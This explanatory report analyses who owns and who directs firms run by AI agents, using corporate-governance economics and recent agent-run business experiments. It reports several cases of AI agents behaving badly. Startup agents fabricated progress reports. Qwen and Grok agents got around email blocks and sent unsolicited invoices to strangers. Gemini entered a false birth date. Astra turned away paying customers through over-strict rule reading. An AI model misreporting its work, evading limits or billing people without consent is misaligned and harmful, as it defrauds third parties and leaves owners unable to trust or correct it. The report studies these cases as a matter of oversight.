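# Who Owns and Who Directs a Firm Run by AI Agents

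## What is the difference between owning a firm and directing it?

A company is a legal person, which means that courts and registers treat it as separate from the people who put money into it and the people who work for it. *Should AI be given legal personality*, a briefing by the British law firm Burges Salmon, explains that a legal person can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The assets of a business therefore belong to the company, and the people we loosely call its owners own shares. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931) wrote that, in strict legal terms, Henry Ford did not own a single factory. A corporation owned them all, and Ford and his family owned the corporation's shares.

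Company law divides the running of a firm among several roles. Shareholders own the shares, which normally carry a claim on the profits and a vote. They elect the directors, who sit on the board and have the legal authority to run the company. The directors appoint managers, who make daily decisions about purchases, staff and production. One person may fill every role in a corner shop, while a large listed company can have a million shareholders, a dozen directors and several layers of managers.

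Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, who would miss the saving if the market price fell. Fagan adds that discretion loses value once a machine can compute the right decision, because the owner can then give the job to the machine.

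An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts along the way (buys, hires, schedules, signs) without a person approving each step. An AI-run firm is one in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. Describing such a firm requires separating title from direction, which people conflate in ordinary speech. *Title* is legal ownership of a firm or an asset, the right that a court or a register would recognise. *Direction* is deciding in practice what the firm and its assets do, whoever holds title.

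### Harrow Cells

Harrow Cells is a hypothetical firm. One human is its only shareholder and only director. The firm has a battery factory, 60 trucks and a 50-megawatt battery connected to the grid. An AI agent makes 10,000 operating decisions a day, and the owner reviews 20 of them.

Four parties matter here. The *owner* holds the shares and, as sole director, has full legal authority to run the business. The *company* owns the factory, the trucks and the grid battery, and every contract is in its name. The *AI agent* orders materials, sets shifts, routes trucks and decides when the grid battery charges and discharges, but it owns nothing. The *developer* trained the underlying model. It has no shares in Harrow Cells and may not know the company exists, but its choices in training affect how the agent decides. Real supply chains are often longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper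 from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, also lists the firms that prepare data, adapt a model to a particular task, build software around it, and sell the result.

Twenty decisions out of 10,000 is 0.2 per cent. Working harder would not close the gap, because reviewing all 10,000 in an eight-hour day would leave the owner less than three seconds for each. The 20 might be the ones that matter, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of who directs the firm. The company register would list one person for every role and would not show that software chose nearly everything the firm did that day.

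### The gap is old

People have worried about businesses being run by people who do not own them since at least 1776, when Adam Smith expected "negligence and profusion" from company directors in charge of other people's money. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits the lawyer Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with the first systematic evidence, in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*.

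Means published the central count of who controlled large American companies in December 1931. He examined who actually had the power to choose the board at each of the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Together, these companies held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

| Who had ultimate control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
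|---|---|---|
| The management | 44% | 58% |
| People using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies or non-voting shares | 21% | 22% |
| A minority shareholder or small group | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder or small group | 5% | 2% |
| Private owners with about 80% or more | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

A management with hardly any shares can control a company by collecting shareholders' proxy votes. At the Pennsylvania Railroad the largest shareholder had 0.34 per cent of the stock and the top twenty together had 2.7 per cent. A small shareholder could skip the annual election, attend and make no difference, or sign a proxy form giving the vote to a committee that the management had picked. Enough people signed for the management to choose its own successors. These figures are rough, since Means had reasonably definite information for just under two-thirds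 of the companies and described many of the percentages as resting on "careful guesses". But small errors would not change the result, because owners of half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies.

Berle and Means concluded in their book that the largest corporations had "no dominant owners" (quoted in Cheffins and Bank) and that control had largely separated from ownership. They feared above all that the people in control would divert profits to themselves, and they looked to the law to stop it.

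Some firms still use share structures that separate votes from economic rights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and no economic rights. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. In the filing, Anthropic warns that buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

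Harrow Cells belongs in the fifth row of the table, next to Ford, because one person holds all the shares and picks the whole board. By the measure that made Berle and Means famous, it has no separation of ownership and control.

Means distinguished ownership (having an interest in the enterprise), control (having power over it) and management (acting on its behalf). For practical purposes, he placed control with whoever could select the board. That test was meant for large companies in which interest and power had separated. At Harrow Cells the owner still has both, and the split is between the owner and the software that acts. Means recognized that this kind of split could matter, since a controlling shareholder might find out only in a crisis how far he had come to depend on the managers he had appointed. His example was John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had dominated Standard Oil of Indiana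 for years with 14.5 per cent of the votes. When Rockefeller asked the chairman to resign, the chairman refused and kept the company's proxy machinery for his own side. Rockefeller won the resulting fight with 59 per cent of the votes outstanding, but four days before the election both sides were reportedly claiming a majority.

### Inside a decision

To see what the agent at Harrow Cells has taken over, it helps to cut a decision into pieces. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, use four:

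- *initiation*: somebody proposes a use of resources or a contract;
- *ratification*: somebody chooses which proposals go ahead;
- *implementation*: somebody carries them out;
- *monitoring*: somebody measures how the deciders performed and rewards them accordingly.

"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) calls proposing and carrying out a decision "decision management", and approving and monitoring it "decision control". It argues that organisations can survive with people in charge who do not bear the financial consequences, provided that those people do not have both management and control of the same decisions. For example, a plant manager proposes a new production line and builds it, while the board approves the line and later checks whether it was profitable.

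Suppose Harrow Cells runs low on cathode powder. The agent notices, picks a supplier, approves the price, places the order and books the delivery. Unless this purchase is one of the 20 that a human ratifies that day, the agent carries out three of the four steps alone. The fourth step, monitoring, is easier for an owner to keep. An owner who never looks at a single purchase can still read the monthly accounts and see whether the firm made money, though the accounts contain little about what the firm is working towards.

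Fama and Jensen discuss firms with one concentrated owner who leaves the management to others. They think such firms are unusual and expect control in them to be simple, with the owner personally ratifying and monitoring the important decisions. Harrow Cells formally fits this description. But Fama and Jensen's theory also depends on who has the detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. When one or a few people have it, they argue that it is efficient for those people to both manage and control the firm, and that the protection against abuse is to make them bear the gains and losses, as in a partnership or a family business. At Harrow Cells the agent has the knowledge, but the protection is missing because an AI agent cannot own shares and has no money to lose. So the firm gives the agent the decision rights of an owner-manager without the matching incentives, a combination that Fama and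 Jensen would not expect to last among people.

A second idea from economics explains what the owner still has. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract covers everything, and treats ownership as a *residual right of control*, the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. Suppose a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't cover a second print run. The owner of the press decides whether to print more.

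Harrow Cells might have a contract with the grid operator that fixes how fast its 50-megawatt battery must respond in an emergency but leaves its use at other times open. Title to the battery gives the company the right to decide that use, and the owner, as sole director, may exercise that right. In practice, though, the agent makes these decisions all day long. Grossman and Hart write that they do not distinguish between ownership and control, and they had little need to when asking when one firm should buy another. For an AI-run firm, the distinction is central. Later economists separated formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The owner of Harrow Cells clearly has formal authority but may have much less real authority.

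### What is new about an AI agent

An AI agent could reasonably be compared to the managers who have run other people's companies for a century or more. Ma and Shleifer point out that, despite Smith's pessimism about such managers, investors have usually got their money back, often with a good return. Economists give many reasons for this, including laws against self-dealing, pay tied to results, boards, lenders, competitors, and the threat of a takeover by someone who would replace the managers.

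Most ways of holding a manager accountable depend on the manager being a person. A claimant can sue a human manager by name. The board can dismiss him, and he would lose his salary and some of his reputation. A court can take his savings or send him to prison. He knows all this when he makes decisions. An AI agent has no legal personality, savings or career. The owner has real power to switch it off or replace it, but doing so is closer to changing a supplier than to punishing an employee.

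The Law Commission concludes that because an AI system cannot be sued or prosecuted, somebody has to find a person, human or corporate, to answer for it. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts its analysis of AI harms from the same premise. This causes little difficulty over an unpaid invoice, because the supplier sues the company, Harrow Cells, as before.

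Problems arise when liability depends on what somebody knew or intended. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and has learned that false statements bring in more money. No employee reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly, but the company did not know about any particular statement, and a prosecutor may struggle to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. It is possible that nobody is guilty. If a human manager had sent the same messages, a court could at least consider what the manager knew or intended. Holding the developer liable instead would also be difficult, because the duties that each firm in an AI supply chain owes to outsiders are still unclear. The Law Commission notes that many harms caused by humans also leave nobody liable, and it does not assume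 that every gap needs filling.

Fagan uses an automated newsletter as an extreme example of the separation between owning a firm and directing it. Software collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes the payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would carry on as before, whereas human managers would still remember whom they had reported to.

The distinction matters for a *warning system*, a standing arrangement to detect early that productive capacity (factories, vehicle fleets, power assets) is passing out of effective human direction. In a slow economy a large new battery plant attracts attention, and people ask who wants it and why. In a fast-growing economy full of automated firms, new plants and fleets would appear every week, nearly all lawful and most profitable, each with a human name on the register. A satellite photograph of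 a second Harrow Cells factory would look the same whether the owner had wanted it or the agent had decided on it without the owner ever opening the file. An observer therefore has to know whose decisions govern the plants and fleets. Whether that means tracking title, direction or both depends on what anyone can find out. Means, who had only human managers to classify, still reported that outsiders often could not tell who was dominant in a company and that insiders frequently did not know either.

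## How much do AI agents already run for human owners?

By late 2026 AI agents had run an office shop, a boutique, a café, a start-up and about two dozen small online businesses for human owners. Most were experiments, most lost money, and together they would be tiny compared with Harrow Cells. They are useful to study because the people who set them up published what the agent decided and when a human had to step in, which ordinary firms seldom do. For each business, the important facts are who holds title, what the agent decides, which decisions people keep for themselves, and what happened. An owner's *reserved powers* are the decisions the owner keeps, such as replacing the agent, withdrawing money or closing the firm.

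Many of the numbers come from companies that build or sell these agents. They benefit from successes, and an AI laboratory can also get a lot of attention from an entertaining failure, so both warrant some caution.

### Shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent managed a shop for the human organisers who owned it. The shop began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, set it up with Anthropic, built the hardware and software, and kept the shelves stocked. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, decided what to sell, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic.

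The first phase, in early 2025, went badly. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. According to Anthropic, an employee asked why the shop offered a 25 per cent staff discount when almost every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, which showed that it could accept an instruction without following it.

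In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and by December 2025 the loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic credits the required checks with much of the improvement.

Anthropic had less success with a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which it made chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. This is a concern for owners who hope to use one agent to supervise another.

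Anthropic kept control of the money by giving Claudius no way to make payments, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the agent initiated purchases and people ratified them. People also stepped in when something odd came up. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Staff also persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won an election to be chief executive, and the organisers had to take the post back. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", partly to carry boxes and partly to get out of trouble.

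The organisers also lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the newspaper's reporters persuaded the system to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026, with a starting budget of $100,000. blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the company signed a three-year lease and let an agent called Luna do whatever it wanted with the space. Luna advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna's decisions included the stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and which two people to hire. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

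Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes Andon Labs' progress from a vending machine to shops and cafés as "one of the more striking demonstrations of autonomous AI". The company kept legal ownership of these businesses throughout.

People kept the final say over dismissal, the decision most likely to end in a lawsuit, when a worker was fired in August 2026. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of the policy it had written. Luna then gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, although most headlines said that an AI had fired the worker.

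Early reports on the shop's business were positive. *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, mentions growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club, but also warns that novelty brings people in only once. By September the novelty seems to have worn off. Slashdot links to a report by the news site SFGate, whose visitor found no customers, nothing useful to buy and a shop losing money fast. One visit is a poor measure of trade, but the losses fit the pattern of the other experiments.

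Andon Labs' café in Stockholm divides the work in the same way. The company owns the business, an agent called Mona runs it, and human baristas make the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff raised the problem, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf labelled "Hall of Shame". They could see every mistake as soon as the goods arrived, although Mona had already placed the order by then, and an online business has no baristas to notice such mistakes.

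### Online businesses

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff founded to find out what a company staffed by agents would be like. Ratliff was chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle, and other agents were the heads of sales, technology and human resources and a junior sales associate. They handled daily operations and built an app, Sloth Surf, which wastes time on the internet on the user's behalf and emails a summary. Ratliff hired one human intern, and an agent supervised her.

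Working with agents gave Ratliff more work, because he had to check whether what they told him had happened. The head of technology once reported in detail that mobile performance had risen by 40 per cent, when nobody had done any development. Ratliff estimates that the agents invent about a tenth of what they say, and once an invention entered an agent's memory, the agent treated it as fact. The head of sales fired the intern by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there.

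Ratliff kept directing HurumoAI mainly because its agents usually stopped working when he stopped prompting them. But when he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, and used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down. In a tightly structured setting, the agents did produce a working prototype of an app within three months. By May 2026 the app had some users, but the company had no revenue.

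The strongest commercial result comes from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that launched a system called Steve-001 on 9 November 2026. Skyfall bought three small online businesses and runs them with Steve, a network of specialised AI agents, so it both owns the businesses and makes the software that operates them. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reported that Skyfall's plan in July was to spend up to $1 million on a business, put the AI in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while gradually reducing human involvement, and double revenue in six months.

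Skyfall's own launch announcement is fairly precise about what people keep. A human owner sets the direction and makes the "business-critical decisions". Before Steve does anything, a piece of software called a policy engine looks at the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers, and compares them with an ordered list of rules. There are four possible outcomes:

- the action goes ahead;
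- it goes ahead and Steve notifies the owner;
- it waits for the owner's approval;
- the engine blocks it.

Skyfall AI gives the example of an owner who lets Steve make refunds of up to $30 and wants to approve anything larger.

This is a sensible answer to the problem at Harrow Cells, since a rule can pick out the few decisions that most need the owner. But the owner then depends on the rule, and one that flags only large refunds would miss a thousand refunds of $29. The engine also applies rules "learnt over time" alongside the owner's, and Steve can rewrite its own code, tests and working methods. It did so after two of its agents kept handing the same job back and forth during a website update, and a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. Skyfall says the owner still controls goals and permissions, and Steve's changes to itself must stay within them. That is reassuring as long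 as a learned rule can never loosen a rule the owner set.

The results are mixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7 per cent at one business, while at another it was still 3 per cent below its level at purchase. Steve had been running the third for only a week. Skyfall's announcement leaves out the 3 per cent and describes the second business as having "stabilized" after five years of decline, which may be accurate even though revenue had not returned to its level at purchase.

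All these figures come from Skyfall, which has an obvious interest in them. The announcement reports growth over the last quarter but says Steve had been running the first two businesses for "over two months", so the comparison may include some weeks before Steve took over. It omits profit and starting revenue, and doubling $500 a month is much easier than doubling $50,000. Skyfall planned to publish a dashboard for each business with the name withheld, which would let outsiders follow the agents' decisions but not verify the revenue independently. A human buyer with fresh money and some marketing skill might also have doubled the revenue of a neglected website.

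The company is offering $2 million to buy five more start-ups and run them "100% autonomously", but the same document reserves the important decisions for a human.

### Left alone with a bank account

All these firms had people close by. Two experiments in the second half of 2026 tried taking them away for about three days.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven agents $300 each, an unlocked computer, a bank account and an email address, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The agents chose their own businesses. The researchers could stop a run, and they recorded every message and action.

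The agents earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. They spent $360 of their $2,100, and running the models cost about another $2,800. Most of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent running on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for faults and sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails customers whenever a business bills them, and sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, it called this a "legitimate sales action". An agent running on Grok 4.5 got around its own email limit the same way and billed people for another $81.

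The researchers halted both runs and cancelled the invoices. In the Qwen case, complaints from people who had received the emails alerted them. Bottleneck Labs had access to the whole record from the first minute, but nobody had read the relevant part in time.

Andon Labs ran a larger test with newer models, starting on 30 November. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and 77 hours to make a profit. The agents picked the products, built the websites, set prices and bought advertising. Andon Labs supplied the accounts and wrote the rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

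| Model | Businesses | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Claude's largest source of revenue was a service printing funeral programmes, which brought in $338 from two sales but made the largest loss of the 15. Three days is a short time to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have spent more on advertising than they earned in the first week.

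The agents also differed in how they treated rules that nobody was there to enforce. Faisal reports that Gemini twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Claude refused to enter one because it would be a false statement about identity. Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf. If an owner rarely checked on the agents, his choice of model therefore also affected what the firm would do in his name.

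AI agents do better in simulations, which supply the customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of $15,515.

Errors also accumulate over long chains of unsupervised decisions. *Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which each step has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong. The chance that ten steps all go right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent will do better if it checks its own work and worse if it stores its own inventions as facts, as Ratliff's did.

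### Batteries, factories and trucks

None of these businesses owned a factory, but software has run physical equipment with little supervision for much longer than it has run shops. Most of that software is a *narrow optimiser*. People fix the goal, the quantities the program may change and the limits it must respect, and the program searches for the best values. A general agent can also choose what to do. Luna, for example, started a book club, which a program for scheduling a battery could not have done.

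Grid batteries are the clearest case of a physical asset that software operates all day. A battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and the owner can also sell a promise to stand ready in case the grid needs help. Bidding software typically works in a loop:

1. It forecasts prices for the coming hours.
2. It calculates the most profitable schedule that the battery can physically follow.
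3. It sends offers to buy or sell to the market.
4. The market operator accepts some of them and instructs the battery to charge or discharge.
5. The software updates its forecast and starts again.

Australia's main electricity market runs in five-minute intervals, or 288 a day. No human trader could comfortably approve every bid at that pace, so the bidding software is designed to work without such approval.

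Suppose the Harrow Cells battery takes in 100 megawatt-hours at night, at $20 each, and loses 15 per cent of the energy. That leaves 85 megawatt-hours to sell in the evening. At $100 each, the firm collects $8,500 for electricity that cost $2,000. Charging and discharging also wear out the battery. If the wear costs $10 per megawatt-hour bought, the firm spends $30 for every 0.85 megawatt-hours it can sell, so the trade is worth making only when the evening price is above about $35. The real calculation has hundreds of time steps and uncertain prices, but it has the same form. People set the figure for wear, the cap on daily use and the share of the battery to hold in reserve, and the program decides when to buy and sell.

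One company can already own a battery while another runs it day to day. The French energy company Neoen developed the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, and Tesla, which supplied the equipment, has used its own bidding program, Autobidder, to trade the battery's output. Tesla sells Autobidder, so its statements about how much the program earns call for the same caution as Skyfall's. Such a program may decide every bid in a day but play no part in deciding whether the owner builds a second battery or sells the first.

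Factories with few or no staff on the floor, called "lights-out" factories because robots can work in the dark, are also older than AI agents. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, on lines that can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. The Chinese company Xiaomi makes similar claims about the phone factory it opened in Beijing in 2024, which it says can produce ten million phones a year. People still direct these factories. Engineers wrote the programs, and managers decide which products to make, how many and for whom. A fully staffed factory could be much closer to Harrow Cells if an agent set the production plan and people carried it out.

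DeVaul mentions a Chinese logistics centre that opened in February 2026 with no workers on site and handles storage and distribution from end to end. He does not name the centre, its owner or a source, so the claim still needs to be verified. Even if it is accurate, it leaves open who decides which goods the centre handles and what it charges.

Vehicle fleets have used route-planning software for decades because people are bad at finding efficient routes. A van with ten deliveries can make them in more than 3.6 million different orders. The American delivery company UPS introduced a system called ORION in the 2010s to plan its drivers' routes, and has estimated that it saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. UPS built ORION for its own use, so it had less reason to exaggerate the savings than a vendor would. People at UPS still decide how many vans to buy and which towns to serve.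 People also make these decisions at driverless taxi companies such as Waymo, whose cars choose their own way through traffic under permits that the company has to obtain.

Narrow software of this kind does little to separate ownership from direction while people set the goals and limits, but it makes a later handover to a general agent easier. The owner of Harrow Cells could put such an agent in charge without replacing the bidding program or the route planner. The agent would only need permission to change their settings, and the trucks and the battery would operate much as before.

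### From advising to deciding

A scale of delegation can run from agents that advise people to agents that make decisions people rarely check. In between are agents that act only when a person prompts them, agents that decide small matters while people approve large ones, and agents that decide nearly everything while people correct their mistakes afterwards. The table also needs a column for how much of the business the software covers, because software that nobody watches may do only one job.

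| Case | Place on the scale | How much of the business |
|---|---|---|
| Route planning with a driver who can depart from the plan | Advises | One task |
| HurumoAI | Acts when prompted; a person checks | Most daily work |
| Project Vend, second phase | Decides prices and stock; people approve purchases | Most of a small shop |
| Steve-001 | Decides small matters; the owner approves large ones | Most of three online businesses |
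| Andon Market | Decides nearly everything; people correct it and review dismissals | A whole shop, except its lease and legal duties |
| Stockholm café | Decides purchases; staff point out mistakes afterwards | Management of a café |
| Bottleneck Labs' agents | Decide; people rarely look, for 72 hours | A whole business with no customers |
| Andon Labs' 15 online businesses | Decide; people rarely look, for 77 hours | A whole business with few customers |
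| Battery bidding | Decides within fixed limits; people rarely look at single bids | One task |
| Unattended production lines | Carry out a plan; people rarely look for days or weeks | One part of production |

These placements are rough, and a single firm can fit several places at once. Luna, for example, set prices alone but could only recommend a dismissal. Steve's position depends on rules that the owner can change in an afternoon, and changing them might move it a long way even if share ownership stayed the same. These cases are also unusual. DeVaul judged in March 2026 that the common pattern was one person using agents to do the work of 10 to 15 people, and that full autonomy was rare outside narrow, low-stakes work.

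Harrow Cells would belong at the far end of both columns. The agents that ran whole businesses unwatched did so for about three days, with at most $1,000 each, while the software that runs valuable equipment unwatched for long periods does a single job with a goal that people chose. None of these cases shows an AI agent directing a factory, a fleet or an energy asset as a whole business. This is only weak evidence that no such firm exists, because most of the detailed accounts come from people who wanted publicity, and a private owner who had handed a factory to an agent would have little reason to tell anyone.

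## When does an owner who can overrule an AI agent stop directing the firm?

The owner of Harrow Cells has the right to overrule the agent on any of its 10,000 daily decisions, but looks at only 20 of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies the same situation among people, and argues that whether a boss with the right to decide actually makes the decision depends on who has the information. A boss who knows little about a choice will usually accept the proposal of a subordinate who knows a lot, for fear of picking something worse. The boss then still has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority.

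### The model

An owner and an agent can carry out one project or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that both would rather do nothing than guess. The owner's favourite project brings the owner a profit of B. The agent's favourite brings the agent a private benefit of b, such as an easier job or better career prospects. Two numbers, α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, describe how well their interests agree. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the owner can expect αB. If the owner's favourite goes ahead, the agent can expect βb.

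Events then run in this order:

1. The owner keeps formal authority or gives it to the agent.
2. Both investigate. The owner learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing. Trying harder raises the probability but costs effort, g(E) for the owner and h(e) for the agent.
3. Whoever lacks formal authority makes a recommendation.
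4. Whoever has formal authority chooses.

Suppose the owner keeps formal authority. With probability E, the owner knows the projects and picks the one that is best for the owner. The agent knows them with probability e. If only the agent knows them, it recommends the project it prefers and the owner accepts. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, which measures the agent's real authority. If neither knows the projects, none is chosen.

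If the owner gives formal authority away, the agent chooses whenever it knows the projects, and the owner's knowledge counts only when the agent has none. The payoffs are:

| | Owner keeps formal authority | Agent has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E) |
| Agent's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − h(e) |

Aghion and Tirole use these payoffs to derive a trade-off between the owner's control and the agent's initiative. When the boss keeps formal authority, a human manager gains from studying the projects only if the boss has not, because a boss who knows which project to pick will ignore his advice. Extra effort is worth (1 − E)b to him, which shrinks as E rises. Close supervision therefore gives the owner more control but fewer ideas from the manager. Giving the manager formal authority makes him work harder,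 but it also leads to more projects that the owner would not have picked. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a firm does best to give each boss slightly too many subordinates, since a boss who has no time to interfere can credibly promise not to.

The argument about initiative applies poorly to software. For an AI agent, b can only stand for whatever its training inclines it to favour, and there is little reason to expect it to search less thoroughly after its owner overrules it. The human staff around it may well lose interest, though. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, found that an employer who needs employees to keep learning may do better to leave decisions with them, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), summarising their work, compares the danger to falling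 asleep at the wheel.

The owner's motive for checking does carry over. When the owner keeps formal authority, extra investigation is worth (1 − αe)B to the owner. If α = 0.9, this is 0.55B with an agent that finds the answer half the time, and 0.145B, about a quarter as much, with one that finds it 95 per cent of the time. An owner therefore has less reason to check a more capable agent, even if its interests are no closer to the owner's.

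### Twenty decisions, weighted two ways

Suppose the owner of Harrow Cells picks the 20 decisions at random and learns everything relevant about each. Then E is 20 divided by 10,000, or 0.002. If e is 0.95, the agent's share of real authority is

(1 − 0.002) × 0.95 ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose the owner picks the 20 largest purchases, and these make up 60 per cent of the day's spending. For an average dollar, E is 0.6, and the agent's share is

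(1 − 0.6) × 0.95 = 0.38.

Both figures are correct for the same firm on the same day. The agent makes nearly all the decisions, but the owner decides where most of the money goes. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for how far a firm "runs itself" has chosen how much weight to give each decision, perhaps without noticing.

Weighting decisions by money, though natural, misses important ones that cost nothing, such as the agent changing the figure for wear in the battery's bidding program or dropping a line from the monthly report. Another way is to weight them by kind. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In an average session, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Whether people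 or the agent directed the work therefore depends on which kind of decision is given more weight.

Aghion and Tirole expect owners to delegate the decisions that matter least to them. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment and union bargaining at headquarters and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. For anyone worried about productive capacity, the decisions to build, sell or convert a plant probably matter most, and a firm might make one a year.

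### How well people check

Both calculations assume that an owner who reviews a decision understands it. Most of the evidence on whether this is true comes from programmers, who started using AI agents early.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic suggests that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder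 tasks.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them, with the share falling from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of involvement as upper limits. But customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build agents and covered 86 systems in use or on trial. Anthropic summarises its result as agents that "tend to be simple and human-supervised".

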